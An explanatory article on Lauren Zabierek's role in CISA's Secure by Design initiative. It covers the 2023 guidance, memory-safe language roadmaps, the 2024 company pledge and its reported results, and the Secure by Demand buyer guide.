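# Lauren Zabierek and CISA's Secure by Design initiative

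## How the initiative began and what Zabierek's role was

Lauren Zabierek is an American cybersecurity policy specialist who was a senior advisor at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2023 to April 2025 and co-led its Secure by Design initiative. She argues that software companies should carry the burden of keeping their products secure, which now falls mostly on their customers. She believes the decision to take on that burden belongs to a company's business leaders, and in The CyberWire's *Secure by Design, Secure by Default, Secure by Demand* (2025) she objected to leaving the security team to persuade everyone else. In November 2026 she and Bob Lord, a former CISA colleague, launched the Software Safety Institute, a nonprofit with the same goal.

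CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the US civilian agency for cyber defence. It advises companies, local governments and the operators of essential systems such as power and water, but it mostly cannot compel them to act. Jack Cable, then a senior technical advisor at the agency, said in Intel's *Inside CISA* that CISA mostly lacks "concrete authorities" and works with private companies on a voluntary basis. This was an awkward position from which to launch Secure by Design, which asks software makers to spend money on improvements that their customers often cannot see.

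### What CISA means by Secure by Design

CISA considers a product Secure by Design if its maker treated customer security as a core business goal before development started. The definition comes from guidance that CISA issued in 2023 with foreign partners, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The standard is reasonable protection against attackers, and the agencies acknowledge that products meeting it will still have vulnerabilities.

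One part of this is Secure by Default, which means that a product is safe as delivered, with the important protections switched on at no extra charge. The agencies compare these protections to seatbelts, which come with every new car.

The case for putting the burden on software makers relies heavily on a third idea, the class of vulnerability. A class is a group of security defects that have the same cause, so that one change of design or tool can prevent them all. SQL injection is one example. SQL is the language many programs use to give commands to a database. Suppose a website asks visitors for a surname and pastes whatever they type into a command to find the matching record. Typing "Smith" brings up the record for Smith. But if a visitor types a quotation mark followed by some SQL, the quotation mark ends the surname early and the database runs the rest as a command, which might return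 every customer's record or delete them all.

The programmer can patch that form by filtering out suspicious characters, but a large product may have hundreds of places where user input reaches the database, and the patch protects only one. As the agencies describe it, a maker fixes one flaw of this kind, and then researchers or attackers find another path through the code that lacks the fix. Parameterised queries remove the cause by sending the database a fixed command with a blank in it and supplying the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text only as a value. A maker that uses them throughout its code prevents this whole class of flaw. Customers can't make that change themselves and can only install each patch as it arrives.

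### The campaign of early 2023

Jen Easterly, CISA's director, and Eric Goldstein, its head of cybersecurity, began the public argument with an article in *Foreign Affairs*. They wrote that Americans had come to accept products with dozens, hundreds or even thousands of defects, and that the burden of security fell on consumers and small organisations, who are often the least able to protect themselves. Google (2023) quoted the passage on its security blog in February and agreed with it. This endorsement from one of the largest software makers was useful to CISA, but it did not commit Google to any action.

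Easterly made the case at Carnegie Mellon University on February 27 in *Unsafe at Any CPU Speed* (2023). The title echoes *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars. She argued that intrusions by China or by criminals are a symptom of unsafe technology. People now blame a hacked company for failing to install a patch without asking why the product needed so many, much as they once blamed car accidents entirely on bad drivers.

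Easterly's most concrete evidence concerned multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. According to the companies' own figures, 95% of iCloud users had it on, compared with fewer than 3% of Twitter users and about a quarter of Microsoft's enterprise customers. Easterly attributed Apple's rate to its decision to turn the protection on by default. The products and their users differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the default, but it's unlikely that Apple's customers are just more careful than Twitter's by such a wide margin.

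Easterly also said that government could go beyond giving advice by using its purchasing power and by working for legislation to stop software makers from disclaiming liability in their contracts and to give a legal safe harbour to companies that develop their products securely. She saw regulation as one tool among several and not a panacea.

Three days later the Biden White House released its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023), which declares that "end users bear too great a burden for mitigating cyber risks." Part of its reasoning is that individuals, small businesses and local governments have little money or attention to spare for security, yet one person's click on a bad link can have national consequences. The White House proposed to move the burden onto the organisations best placed to reduce the risk, and to change incentives to favour long-term investment. The Strategy gives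 responsibility not only to software makers but also to the owners and operators of systems that hold people's data or keep essential services running, many of whom are the software makers' customers.

CISA's first white paper on Secure by Design, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, came out in April 2023 and focused on technology makers. Ten agencies signed it, a record for a CISA document: CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The paper set out three broad principles for company leaders, along with fairly specific advice. According to a summary at the time by Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, it advised makers to get rid of default passwords and stop charging extra for good audit logs, which let customers trace intruders.

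They should also replace "hardening guides" with "loosening guides". A hardening guide lists the settings a customer has to change to make a product safe. With a loosening guide, the product comes with its protections turned on, and the guide explains which ones the customer may relax and what risks follow. This matters most for customers who never read the guide, because they are protected without having to change any settings.

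The paper also advised customers that if a company chose to accept the risk of a particular product, a senior executive should approve that choice in writing and the board should get regular updates on it.

### Why it had not happened already

The week after the paper came out, CISA advisors Bob Lord, Jack Cable and Grant Dasher published an explanation on the agency's blog. Zabierek did not co-write the post.

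They said there was no single root cause. Customers want new features quickly. Makers build with unvetted third-party components, and even software that looks simple is complicated inside. Products also have to connect to other systems, let customers extend them, and keep working with older technology. This last requirement, backward compatibility, directly weakens security. The agencies noted in their later guidance that some products still use networking protocols from the 1990s or 2000s that are now known to be unsafe.

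The advisors say economic incentives affect all of these factors. Software makers have no constraint comparable to the laws of physics and centuries of building codes that builders have to respect.

The advisors conceded that the idea was old. Other industries call it product quality or safety engineering, and people in the software industry had been pointing out the same problems for decades. After Russian hackers got into US government systems through SolarWinds software, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2021), in *Russia’s SolarWinds Attack and Software Security*, accused software companies of raising their profits by secretly pushing risk onto customers. A year later, CNAS's *The Cyber Social Contract* (2022) made the related complaint that responsibility for systemic risk was poorly distributed. CISA mostly added official weight in 2023, when ten government agencies told software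 makers that the problem was theirs to fix.

Official backing might not be enough. Schneier had concluded that the fix required regulation as well as transparency. If the advisors were right that incentives lay behind the other causes, advice alone would leave the main cause in place. The blog post ended by calling on technology executives to commit to the principles and publish a plan for meeting them, which is about as much as an agency can ask when it can't compel companies to act. Easterly's liability proposals would have changed the incentives more directly, but Congress would have had to pass them.

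### Zabierek's path to CISA

Zabierek came to the subject through intelligence and policy work. The fullest account of her career is *Lauren Zabierek*, a biography published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank she later joined. She started as an Air Force intelligence officer, leading three teams that produced geospatial intelligence (analysis of imagery and location data) for rescue operations and combat targeting. After consulting at Deloitte, she spent six years as a civilian analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and deployed to war zones three times. She then became an early member of Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about cyber threats, and set up its public-sector team.

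Zabierek earned a mid-career master's degree at the Harvard Kennedy School in 2019, and the school's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs hired her to run its Cyber Project. While there, she co-founded #ShareTheMicInCyber, a social media campaign to raise the profile of Black people in cybersecurity.

Her writing from those years only partly anticipates the later argument. The Belfer Center's *Toward a Collaborative Cyber Defense and Enhanced Threat Intelligence Structure*, which she and several colleagues published in August 2021, is about how government and business share warnings of attacks. Its main proposal was to turn CISA's ten regional offices into centres where analysts from both sides would work next to each other. The paper also argues that it is untenable to rely on the private sector to carry the burden of security for the nation, and that the government should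 take over chores such as stripping identifying details from shared data. By 2023 Zabierek was arguing that one part of the private sector should carry more of that burden. The two positions are compatible, since the earlier paper was mainly concerned with companies as targets of attack, but her focus had shifted to companies whose products let attackers in.

The 2021 paper's treatment of incentives is closer to Zabierek's later work. The paper favoured federal laws on data privacy and breach notification, partly because these would lead companies to invest more in security. It also suggested full liability protection for participants in data sharing that met a security baseline, and described a voluntary federal programme for exchanging threat data that had attracted only 219 private organisations by 2018.

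In a later essay, *The New Frontier of Democratic Self-Defense*, Zabierek proposed a joint cyber body for the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. She suggested that its members develop a "social contract" for cybersecurity, setting out what citizens could expect of their governments and what the nation needed from its citizens. Agencies from all five countries went on to sign the April 2023 white paper. This is weak evidence of her influence because, as she noted, the same agencies were already issuing joint advisories when she wrote the essay.

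### What "co-led" meant

Zabierek joined a campaign that others had started. She was appointed at CISA in January 2023, according to To The Point, a podcast on which she appeared. In Synack's *Lauren Zabierek on “sharing the mic” in cybersecurity*, an interview from that summer, she said she had been there for six months, which fits that date. So she arrived only weeks before Easterly's speech and the release of the Strategy, which had already gone through months of consultation. Lord had been at the agency since 2022, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

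CISA does not seem to have hired her specifically for Secure by Design either. The Belfer Center's *Lauren Zabierek Named Senior Policy Advisor for U.S. Cybersecurity Agency* does not mention the initiative. It describes a general policy job in which she would advise Goldstein, sit on the cybersecurity division's senior leadership team, and handle questions from Congress and the administration as they arose. In the summer interview she called the initiative "one of the efforts" she was working on. Her role in it was clearer by December, when *Three CISA Senior Advisers on Secure by Design* (Rosenzweig, Cable and colleagues, 2023) introduced her, Cable and Lord as the agency's senior advisors on the subject.

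The word "co-led" comes from biographies written after she left. MeriTalk said that she and Lord "helped lead" the initiative alongside Cable, and BSides Las Vegas' *Lauren Zabierek* (2025), a security conference page, refers to three leaders. These descriptions are consistent if "co-led" means that she was one of three advisors leading the work under Easterly and Goldstein. When Lord left, he said the work was "never a solo effort" and credited hundreds of people in and outside government.

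Job titles are the best clue to how the advisors divided the work. Lord and Cable were technical advisors, and Zabierek was a policy advisor. Lord had run security at Yahoo and at the Democratic National Committee (Security Magazine, *Bob Lord named Senior Technical Advisor at CISA*). Cable was known for finding vulnerabilities in large companies' systems, and Dasher had designed security-critical infrastructure at a large technology company. Later in 2023 CISA added a part-time technical advisor, the former Twitter security chief Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge (SecurityWeek, *CISA Hires ‘Mudge’ to Work on Security-by-Design Principles*). Zabierek told Synack that her job was to bring organisations together, build coalitions and look for possible solutions. Her other assignments included setting up CISA's Cyber Response and Recovery Fund programme.

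Zabierek described the team's study of car safety in some detail. She said American carmakers of the 1950s and 1960s built for speed and style until Nader's campaigning and action by Congress pushed them to design safety in, and that deaths from crashes then fell steeply. She could not remember whether the number of crashes had risen or fallen. The history supports her main point, that manufacturers can prevent harm that careful users cannot. It is less encouraging for a voluntary initiative, because by her own account much of the change depended on Congress.

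In *Secure by Design*, a December 2023 interview with Forcepoint, Zabierek described the April white paper as "putting our stake in the ground". She said that companies mostly accepted the reasons for it, but that one of their biggest questions was who would pay. She had no settled answer, and spoke instead of building norms and momentum among customers, software makers, universities and think tanks.

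## The 2023 guidance and the case for memory-safe languages

CISA announced a second edition of its April white paper, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, on October 17, 2023, at a conference in Singapore. Readers had mostly asked for more detail on the paper's three principles. The new edition explains what a company would have to do to follow each one and what it could publish to show that it had. It grew from 14 pages to 36. David Wheeler of the Open Source Security Foundation, who compared the two editions in *Secure by Design: Guidance from Governments* (2023), thought that most of the growth was new material and some was formatting.

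### How the agencies revised the paper

Hundreds of people, companies and nonprofits commented on the first edition, according to CISA. Cyber Daily's *CISA and international agencies release updated secure-by-design white paper* (2023) describes three summits that the agency also held: an internal meeting on the basic obstacles, one with companies that make software for schools, and one on how universities train programmers. CISA staff also took the April paper to DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, and asked hackers to go over it with a red pen.

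The schools summit had the most concrete result, a pledge by education software companies to work on the principles. Zabierek told Forcepoint that five or six companies signed at first and that the number had since reached 11. The summit also raised a problem that CISA did not solve. Some large companies have built "well-lit paths" for their programmers, tools that make the secure way to write code also the easiest, but most small companies can't afford to build their own.

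Eight more agencies signed the October edition, bringing the total to 18. Seven were from the Czech Republic, Israel, Japan (two agencies), Norway, Singapore and South Korea, and the eighth was a network of response teams run by the Organization of American States. Zabierek saw a benefit for companies, which would spend less on compliance if countries had similar requirements. But signing did not oblige any country to align its rules with the others'. The European Union was preparing a binding law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which the guidance mentions with approval.

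The guidance lists agencies as its authors, so Zabierek's share of the text is unknown. It is also unclear whether she helped write *The Next Chapter of Secure by Design*, posted the same day in CISA's *Secure by Design Blogs*, because Cyber Daily attributed it to four senior CISA executives without naming them. She did explain the new edition publicly, on the Forcepoint podcast and in two video interviews, Ziadeh's *CISA’s Lauren Zabierek on Updated Secure-by-Design Guidelines* (2023) and GovCIO Media's *Inside CISA’s ‘Secure by Design’ Framework*.

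### The three principles

The first principle is that a company should take ownership of its customers' security outcomes. The agencies want companies to judge themselves by how secure their customers are rather than by their own investment in security. By this measure, the low use of multi-factor authentication among Twitter's users would count as a failure, even though the company offered it.

The agencies suggest field tests, in which a company watches customers install and use the product to see whether they follow the hardening guide correctly and whether the protections stop real attacks. Zabierek said the tests check whether a product is easy to use safely, as well as whether it works. She pointed out that a customer with many products also has many hardening guides, and said companies should shorten the guides or try to get rid of them. The agencies also want products to prompt customers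 to fix unsafe settings. An administrator who has not set up multi-factor authentication might get a warning at every login, like the chime in a car when someone hasn't buckled up, or lose some features until it is turned on.

Owning the outcome also affects prices. Many companies charge extra for single sign-on, which lets employees reach all their programs through one well-protected account. Companies have argued that few customers ask for such features and that the features are expensive to maintain. The agencies reply that many customers don't understand the benefit and few will complain. They add that every feature costs money to maintain, yet companies rarely charge extra for keeping a service running or for not corrupting the customer's data. This seems right as an argument about fairness, though it means all customers pay a little more for protections that only some would have chosen.

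Security logs were the best example at the time of what a voluntary approach could achieve. Hackers with suspected links to the Chinese state had stolen thousands of emails from the State Department and other government customers of Microsoft. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Microsoft then agreed with CISA to stop charging customers for security logs. The voluntary approach changed a large company's pricing, but only after an embarrassing attack on the company's most important customer had added pressure.

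A company can support its claim to follow this principle by publishing a promise never to charge extra for security, a description of its secure development practices, and anonymised data on how its protections perform in the field. The agencies accept that few companies could do all this at first and that no single document would be strong evidence.

Most of what the agencies ask companies to publish falls under the second principle, radical transparency and accountability. This includes figures such as the percentage of customers who use multi-factor authentication, the percentage on the latest version of the product, and how many still rely on unsafe old protocols. The agencies also want companies to publish a list of the components in each product, a policy that protects outside researchers who report flaws, and complete records, including root causes, in CVE, the public system for cataloguing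 vulnerabilities. If enough companies provide the root causes, anyone can see which classes of vulnerability are most common and whether they are becoming rarer.

Companies often worry that openness gives attackers a roadmap. The agencies answer that attackers are "doing just fine without such roadmaps", while defenders at other companies have to solve the same problems alone. Zabierek similarly told Forcepoint that some organisations were already building secure products, but CISA did not yet know about all of them. She hoped companies would be more willing to follow their peers than a government agency.

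This evidence is weak because companies choose what to publish and nobody checks it. Cybersecurity Dive gave design documents, training certificates and build logs as examples of the "artifacts" CISA had in mind. A training certificate shows effort, and under the first principle companies should not measure themselves by effort. Adoption and patching rates are much better evidence. Counting the vulnerabilities in a company's products is misleading because a company that starts looking harder will find and report more of them. The agencies warn against counting CVEs for this reason.

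Under the third principle, "lead from the top", business executives have to manage customer security themselves. The agencies object to the phrase "executive buy-in" because it implies that someone had to sell the idea to the executives. They ask for a named senior executive with power over product investment, regular reports to the board on how the product affects customers' security, and promotions and bonuses that depend partly on that security. A listed company can add a section on its security programme to its annual report, as carmakers do for passenger safety.

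Some readers had asked why this principle was necessary if a company was already following the other two. The agencies answered by quoting the quality expert J. M. Juran, who wrote that he knew of no company that had become a leader in quality without its top managers personally guiding the effort. That is one expert's experience of other industries, and it would leave out companies that tried the same thing and failed. Zabierek said the guidance is aimed at business leaders because the decision is theirs, and that they can't just tell the technical staff to make it happen without the necessary incentives, tools and money.

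### What remained open

Zabierek said she saw little disagreement about why companies should adopt the principles, but a lot about how. She described the guidance as a set of options and "not a checklist", which gives companies flexibility but makes it hard to tell whether they have complied. The interviewers suggested a security label or rating for software. She was interested, and mentioned a report from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by car insurers, that a five-star rating attracted more customers to a car. She did not know what a software equivalent would look like.

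She hoped that customers would press software makers, who would then press the companies that sell them components. Computer chips would need attention later. This approach suits open-source software poorly. Wheeler noted that its users often don't pay the developers, so they can't apply pressure by refusing to buy, and that some of the advice only makes sense for finished products. He thought the guidance was written for large companies. The agencies say that smaller ones may struggle with many of the suggestions.

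The guidance also applies to makers of AI systems. The agencies say briefly that all three principles hold for AI, that ordinary security practices still matter, and that some practices may need to change to suit AI, but they don't specify which. Elsewhere they say that a company's list of components should cover the data and models used in machine learning. CISA had already said in August that AI must be secure by design, in a blog post titled *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*.

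CISA asked for more help with the open questions in a formal request for information, which invited written comments until February 20, 2024. Paul Rosenzweig and colleagues write in their introduction to the December 2023 Lawfare discussion that Rosenzweig asked Zabierek, Cable and Lord what research would help them define a standard for Secure by Design. Looking back on two years of Lawfare's research, Ghaffari-Tabrizi, Sherman and Rosenzweig still counted developing metrics among the main challenges, along with competing models of legal liability.

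### How memory safety defects work

Memory safety vulnerabilities get their own roadmap in the October guidance. These defects let a program read or write memory that it should not touch. Lord described them to FedTech (2024) as one of the "repeat offenders" among coding errors. He had made the case for memory safety in a September 2023 post, *The Urgent Need for Memory Safety in Software Products*, published under his byline alone. He wrote that engineers had known about the danger for over half a century.

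Suppose a program written in C, a language from the 1970s that is still common in operating systems, sets aside 16 bytes of memory for a username. The next 8 bytes hold the address of the instruction the program will run when it has finished with the name. C does not check whether data fits the space set aside for it. If the programmer forgets to check and an attacker sends 24 bytes, the first 16 fill the space and the last 8 overwrite the address. When the program finishes with the name, it jumps to the location the attacker chose, and the attacker may then be able to take control of the machine.

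This is a buffer overflow. CISA has cited real ones in Windows, the Linux kernel and VPN products, according to TechSpot's *US cyber defense agency urges developers to eliminate buffer overflow vulnerabilities*.

A memory-safe language stops the attack with a bounds check. The program records the length of the space and compares the position with that length before each write. Positions 0 to 15 are allowed. The attempt to write the 17th byte, at position 16, fails, and the program reports an error or shuts down. The attacker may still crash the program this way, but a crash is usually much less serious than a takeover.

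Bounds checks don't catch every memory safety defect. One part of a program might release those 16 bytes when it finishes with them, and another part might then use them to store a password. If the first part still has a reference to the bytes, it can read or change the password without going outside them. Java and Go prevent this with garbage collection, which releases memory only once nothing in the program refers to it.

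Rust prevents it with ownership rules, which the compiler enforces before the program runs. Each piece of data has one owner, and the program releases the memory when the owner goes away. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but the compiler rejects any program in which a borrowed reference could outlive the owner. In the password example, the programmer would get an error message and have to fix the code. These checks don't slow the program down when it runs, which makes Rust attractive for work where programmers used to choose C for its speed.

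Rust does allow operations that the compiler can't verify, because some tasks, such as controlling hardware or calling an old library written in C, need them. A programmer can put these operations in a block marked "unsafe", where the code may follow a raw memory address or skip a bounds check. A mistake there can cause the same overflow as in C, and can corrupt data that the safe part of the program relies on. But reviewers know where to look, whereas in a C program the dangerous line could be almost anywhere.

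### The roadmaps and the evidence for them

CISA published *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* on December 6, 2023, with the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand. It is part of the Secure by Design campaign that Zabierek helped lead, but there is no sign that she wrote any of it. The agencies ask senior executives at every software maker to prioritise memory-safe languages and to publish a roadmap explaining how the company will eliminate memory safety defects from its products. Neal Ziring, technical director of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said in Industrial Cyber's *Global security agencies push for memory safe roadmaps to address software vulnerabilities* that the roadmaps needed clear goals and timelines.

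The October guidance had already suggested some contents for such a roadmap, including changes to hiring, training and code review, and help for open-source projects making the same move. When CISA (2023) released the December guide, it pointed out that the roadmap applies all three principles to one problem. The company accepts responsibility for the defects, tells the public what it will do about them, and puts an executive in charge. Unlike most of the other suggested evidence, the roadmap also gives customers something they can check later. The company pledge of 2024 took a similar approach to whole classes of vulnerability.

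The agencies relied on figures from companies with very large C and C++ codebases. According to TechSpot's *Use Rust or C#, abandon C++*, memory safety defects made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft had fixed since 2006, and Google put the share at 67% for zero-days (flaws that attackers can use before the maker has a fix) found in 2021. Information Security Buzz reports that a later guide, which CISA (2025) and the NSA released two months after Zabierek left CISA, cites studies with shares of 66% to 75% on major platforms.

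These shares do not apply to all software. Operating systems and browsers consist largely of C and C++. A company that writes web applications in Java would have far fewer such defects to eliminate, but it would still be exposed through the third-party code it uses. In a June 2024 study of critical open-source projects, CISA and its partners found that more than half contained code in memory-unsafe languages, according to SiliconANGLE's *CISA joint guidance warns of memory safety vulnerabilities in open-source projects* (2024).

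A high share also shows only that the problem is large. Better evidence that changing languages works comes from Android, Google's phone operating system, where programmers began writing much of their new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages. Google has reported that memory safety defects fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025. Other security work during those years may explain some of the drop, but it's hard to explain most of it without the change in languages.

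### Objections

The most common objection is the cost of rewriting old code. In *The Underappreciated Criticality of Memory Safety*, published in the Journal of Cyber Policy, Joe Saunders of the security company RunSafe gave the example of Schneider Electric, an industrial equipment maker with thousands of products that stay in use for 10 to 30 years. He argued that replacing their software would take years, while the risks exist now. The difficulty he describes is real, though he has an interest in this conclusion because RunSafe sells a tool that protects memory without a rewrite.

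The agencies say that companies can start with new software and extend the practice to other products over time, without rewriting everything. They concede that a move to memory-safe languages may not be possible in all cases. They also suggest wrappers, a layer of memory-safe code around an old program. A wrapper could reject the 24-byte username before it reached the old code, though it would not repair a defect that ordinary-looking input can trigger. Android's results are encouraging because Google achieved them mostly by changing how it wrote new code and leaving the old code in place. That approach helps less with a factory controller that gets little new code.

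No language prevents every kind of defect. SQL injection works against Java programs as well as C ones, and a product written in Rust can ship with a default password. The Log4j flaw of 2021, which let attackers run their own code on servers around the world, was in a library written in Java. The agencies did not claim that a language makes a product secure. The October guidance lists memory-safe languages as one of many practices, along with parameterised queries and code review.

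The hardest objection to answer is that companies may be able to make C and C++ code safe enough without switching languages. Some defences only make an attack harder. Address space layout randomisation moves a program's contents around in memory, so the attacker in the username example does not know which address to put in the last 8 bytes. Control-flow integrity verifies that a jump leads somewhere the program could legitimately go. The agencies say such measures help with old code in the short term, but they still prefer languages that eliminate the defect.

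Other approaches come closer to eliminating it. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and its partners, attaches limits to each memory address a program uses, and the processor blocks any access beyond them. It would then block the 17th byte of the username even in an old C program, once the company had recompiled the program for the new chip. Fil-C, a newer compiler, adds similar checks to C and C++ programs in software, so it needs no special hardware, but the programs run more slowly. The October guidance recommends CHERI-type hardware alongside memory-safe languages. In 2025, CISA still described the languages as the most comprehensive protection against these defects, which is probably right for new code. But a company that could get the same protection for old code by recompiling it would have little reason to rewrite it, and could explain this in a good roadmap.

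## The company pledge, customer demand and her departure from CISA, 2024 to April 2025

On April 25, 2024, Zabierek took part in *The Secure By Design imperative* (2024), a review of the initiative's first year by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. She was on a panel with Jack Cable and Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software company Chainguard. The organisers wanted to know which companies had adopted the principles, what was stopping the others, and how outsiders such as insurers could help. According to MeriTalk, Cable said that customers should join CISA in asking for secure products. In a recorded message, Easterly listed seven lines of work for the second year, including getting commitments from software makers and helping customers press for better products. CISA launched a pledge for makers two weeks later and a guide for buyers in August.

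### What the companies promised

CISA announced the pledge on May 8 during the RSA Conference, a large security industry event in San Francisco. CISA named 68 companies that had signed, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft, Cisco, IBM and Lorenc's Chainguard. The pledge covers software and cloud services for organisations. It leaves out consumer products and physical devices, though companies may report progress on those too.

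Each company promised to make a good-faith effort towards seven goals in the year after it signed. The examples of evidence in the table come from CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, but companies may show progress in other ways.

| Goal | What to show within a year | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Actions that measurably increase its use across the company's products | Figures on use over time, by type of user |
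| Default passwords | Measurable progress in reducing them | Number of products that still have them |
| Classes of vulnerability | Actions towards a significant, measurable reduction in at least one class | Analysis of the root causes of the company's CVEs over time |
| Security patches | Actions that measurably increase how many customers install them | Share of users on each version of a product |
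| Vulnerability disclosure policy | A public policy that allows outsiders to test products, rules out legal action against those who follow it in good faith, and lets them report and publish flaws | The policy itself |
| CVE records | The root cause and a standard product name in every record, and prompt records for at least the serious flaws that customers must patch or attackers are using | The records themselves |
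| Evidence of intrusions | A measurable increase in customers' ability to find signs of a break-in | Policy on which logs customers get and how long the company keeps them |

The team worked with software companies and technical experts on a pledge that companies would sign, with actions concrete enough to measure. Zabierek told The CyberWire that the team did not want one that amounted to "Yay, I'm going to make more secure software". She called the 68 signatures at the launch "incredible".

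The pledge's goals name specific security practices but mostly don't specify how much a company must improve. A company has to measurably increase the use of multi-factor authentication, for example, but an increase of one percentage point would count. It can also meet that goal by changing the product, such as by turning multi-factor authentication on by default, without showing that more customers use it. Zabierek's summary of the pledge was a little stronger than the text. She mentioned eliminating entire classes of vulnerability and enabling multi-factor authentication by default, but companies only have to work on reducing one class, and the default setting is one suggested approach. The goals on disclosure policies and CVE records are the strictest, because an outsider can look up whether a company has met them.

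The pledge is not legally binding, and CISA neither enforces it nor checks whether companies keep to it. If a company makes no progress on a goal, CISA encourages it to explain privately what it tried and what got in the way, and preferably to publish its approach as well.

Zabierek kept promoting the pledge after the launch. She and Cable discussed it on a GovCIO Media podcast, *How CISA’s ‘Secure by Design’ Guides Cybersecurity in Software Development*, when just over 100 companies had signed. She also joined a Silicon Valley Defense Group webinar, *SVDG Talks CISA’s “Secure by Design” Pledge*, with an executive from BigID (one of the first signatories), the staff director of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and a technology investor. Investors were a sensible audience because the initiative was meant to get business leaders to make security decisions, and investors have more influence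 over those leaders than a security team does.

### What the signatories reported

The number of signatories grew quickly. It reached 248 by the six-month mark, according to The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, and Zabierek said it was over 300 by the time she left. CISA's undated list, *Secure by Design Pledge Signers*, has 267 names.

Several large companies described real changes. In The Record's article *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge*, AWS said that nearly 700,000 customers had enrolled in multi-factor authentication for the first time, counting from April 2024. In July it had begun to require multi-factor authentication for administrator accounts. AWS did not say what share of its customers had newly enrolled. The count also starts the month before the pledge, and the company's security chief said AWS was already "well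 aligned" with the goals when it signed.

Okta, which sells login systems, told The Record that 91% of its customers' administrators used multi-factor authentication and that it was aiming for 100%. It had completed three of the seven goals and expected to finish the others on time. The 91% shows that Okta was doing well, but without an earlier figure it does not show the increase the pledge calls for.

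Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, worked on two classes of vulnerability, injection flaws (including the SQL injection described earlier) and "secrets" (passwords and keys that programmers leave in code, where an intruder could find them). Pulla, Trishna and Lilly explain in *Demonstrating reduction of vulnerability classes* how the company's security team wrote new rules for a tool that scans every proposed change to the code. The team first ran the rules in a monitoring mode to find false alarms. After tuning them, it set the tool to block any change that broke a rule until the programmer fixed the problem.

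Pulla and colleagues report 79% fewer secrets in the code than in the previous quarter, and 44% fewer potential injection flaws. The method is a good example of what CISA wanted, because it prevents the same mistake throughout the company's code. The percentages are harder to interpret, because a 79% drop could be from 1,000 secrets to 210 or from 100 to 21, and the company was changing the rules of its counting tool at the time.

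Other signatories had done much of the work before they signed. Sophos, a security company, already required multi-factor authentication for all users. Fortinet, which makes firewalls, had eliminated default passwords and published a disclosure policy. After signing, Fortinet turned on automatic updates for its entry-level devices. Its security chief said this had measurably increased patching, but The Record gives no figure.

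Cable made the fairly modest claim that the pledge helped companies make incremental improvements faster than before. That is plausible, and private meetings could have helped as well as public reports. From July 2024, CISA held monthly meetings where about 150 people heard other companies describe their progress on a particular goal. But companies' own reports can't show how much they would have done without the pledge, which would take a comparison with similar companies that did not sign. The reports also don't show whether customers suffered fewer break-ins, which matters most if makers are supposed to take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes.

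Most signatories may not have published anything. Cable told The Record that there had been "maybe 15 or so reports" with measurable progress after six months, before any company had reached its deadline. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* page, which includes Microsoft's one-year report, lists only ten companies, about 3% of the signatories when Zabierek left. The true number of companies that published is higher. Bugcrowd, a signatory that runs disclosure programmes for other companies, praised Tenable and Trend Micro for publishing detailed progress, but the page lists neither.

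These gaps matter because CISA was relying on publicity to hold companies to their promises. Cable said the agency would not necessarily remove companies that did nothing, since customers should be able to see who had failed to follow through. A missing report would reveal that failure only if the list were complete, and customers can't tell from CISA's page whether a company did nothing or published a report that the agency didn't link to.

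CISA also planned to have a civil-society organisation judge progress independently. Cable said the main reason, more than a lack of resources, was that CISA should not both organise the pledge and judge who had met it. An outside review would have helped with most of the problems above if companies had given the reviewers unpublished figures.

### Helping customers ask for security

According to Zabierek, software companies told CISA that customers weren't asking for more security, while customers told the agency they wanted it but didn't know how to get it or what to ask for. Both accounts can be true, since a salesperson can't easily tell a customer who doesn't know what to ask for from one who doesn't care.

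CISA and the FBI tried to give buyers the questions to ask in the *Secure by Demand Guide* (2024). They first distinguish enterprise security, which is how well a company protects its own offices, staff accounts and networks, from product security, which is how well its products resist attack. Buyers often check only enterprise security, because most compliance standards focus on it. A software maker can have a certificate for its internal systems and still sell a program full of SQL injection flaws.

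The questions follow the pledge closely. They cover whether the maker turns on multi-factor authentication by default at no cost, whether it charges extra for single sign-on, and whether it has eliminated default passwords. They also cover which classes of vulnerability it has dealt with throughout its products, whether it has a roadmap for the rest, and whether its cloud customers get at least six months of security logs without paying more. The agencies added questions about the components that makers get from others, including how the maker vets open-source code and whether it helps maintain that code.

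Buyers can check some of the answers without trusting the maker. A price list shows whether single sign-on costs extra, a disclosure policy should be on a public web page, and anyone can read CVE records. A school district choosing between two payroll programs could rule one out in an afternoon because the basic version has no security logs, but it would have much more trouble finding out whether the other maker uses parameterised queries throughout its code. The answer to the guide's first question, whether the maker has signed the pledge and what progress it has reported, depends on evidence that nobody has verified.

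The agencies also recommend that buyers write product security requirements into contracts where appropriate and keep assessing the maker after the purchase. A contract could give a customer a means of enforcement, which the pledge lacks. Large customers would benefit most, because a small business usually has to accept the maker's standard terms.

Easterly relied even more heavily on customers in *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, writing that "Software won't get safer until we demand it." She noted that in 2007 MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE programme for the government, identified 13 "unforgivable" software defects that makers already knew how to prevent. Ten of them were still on its list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses in 2024.

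### Was it enough to be voluntary?

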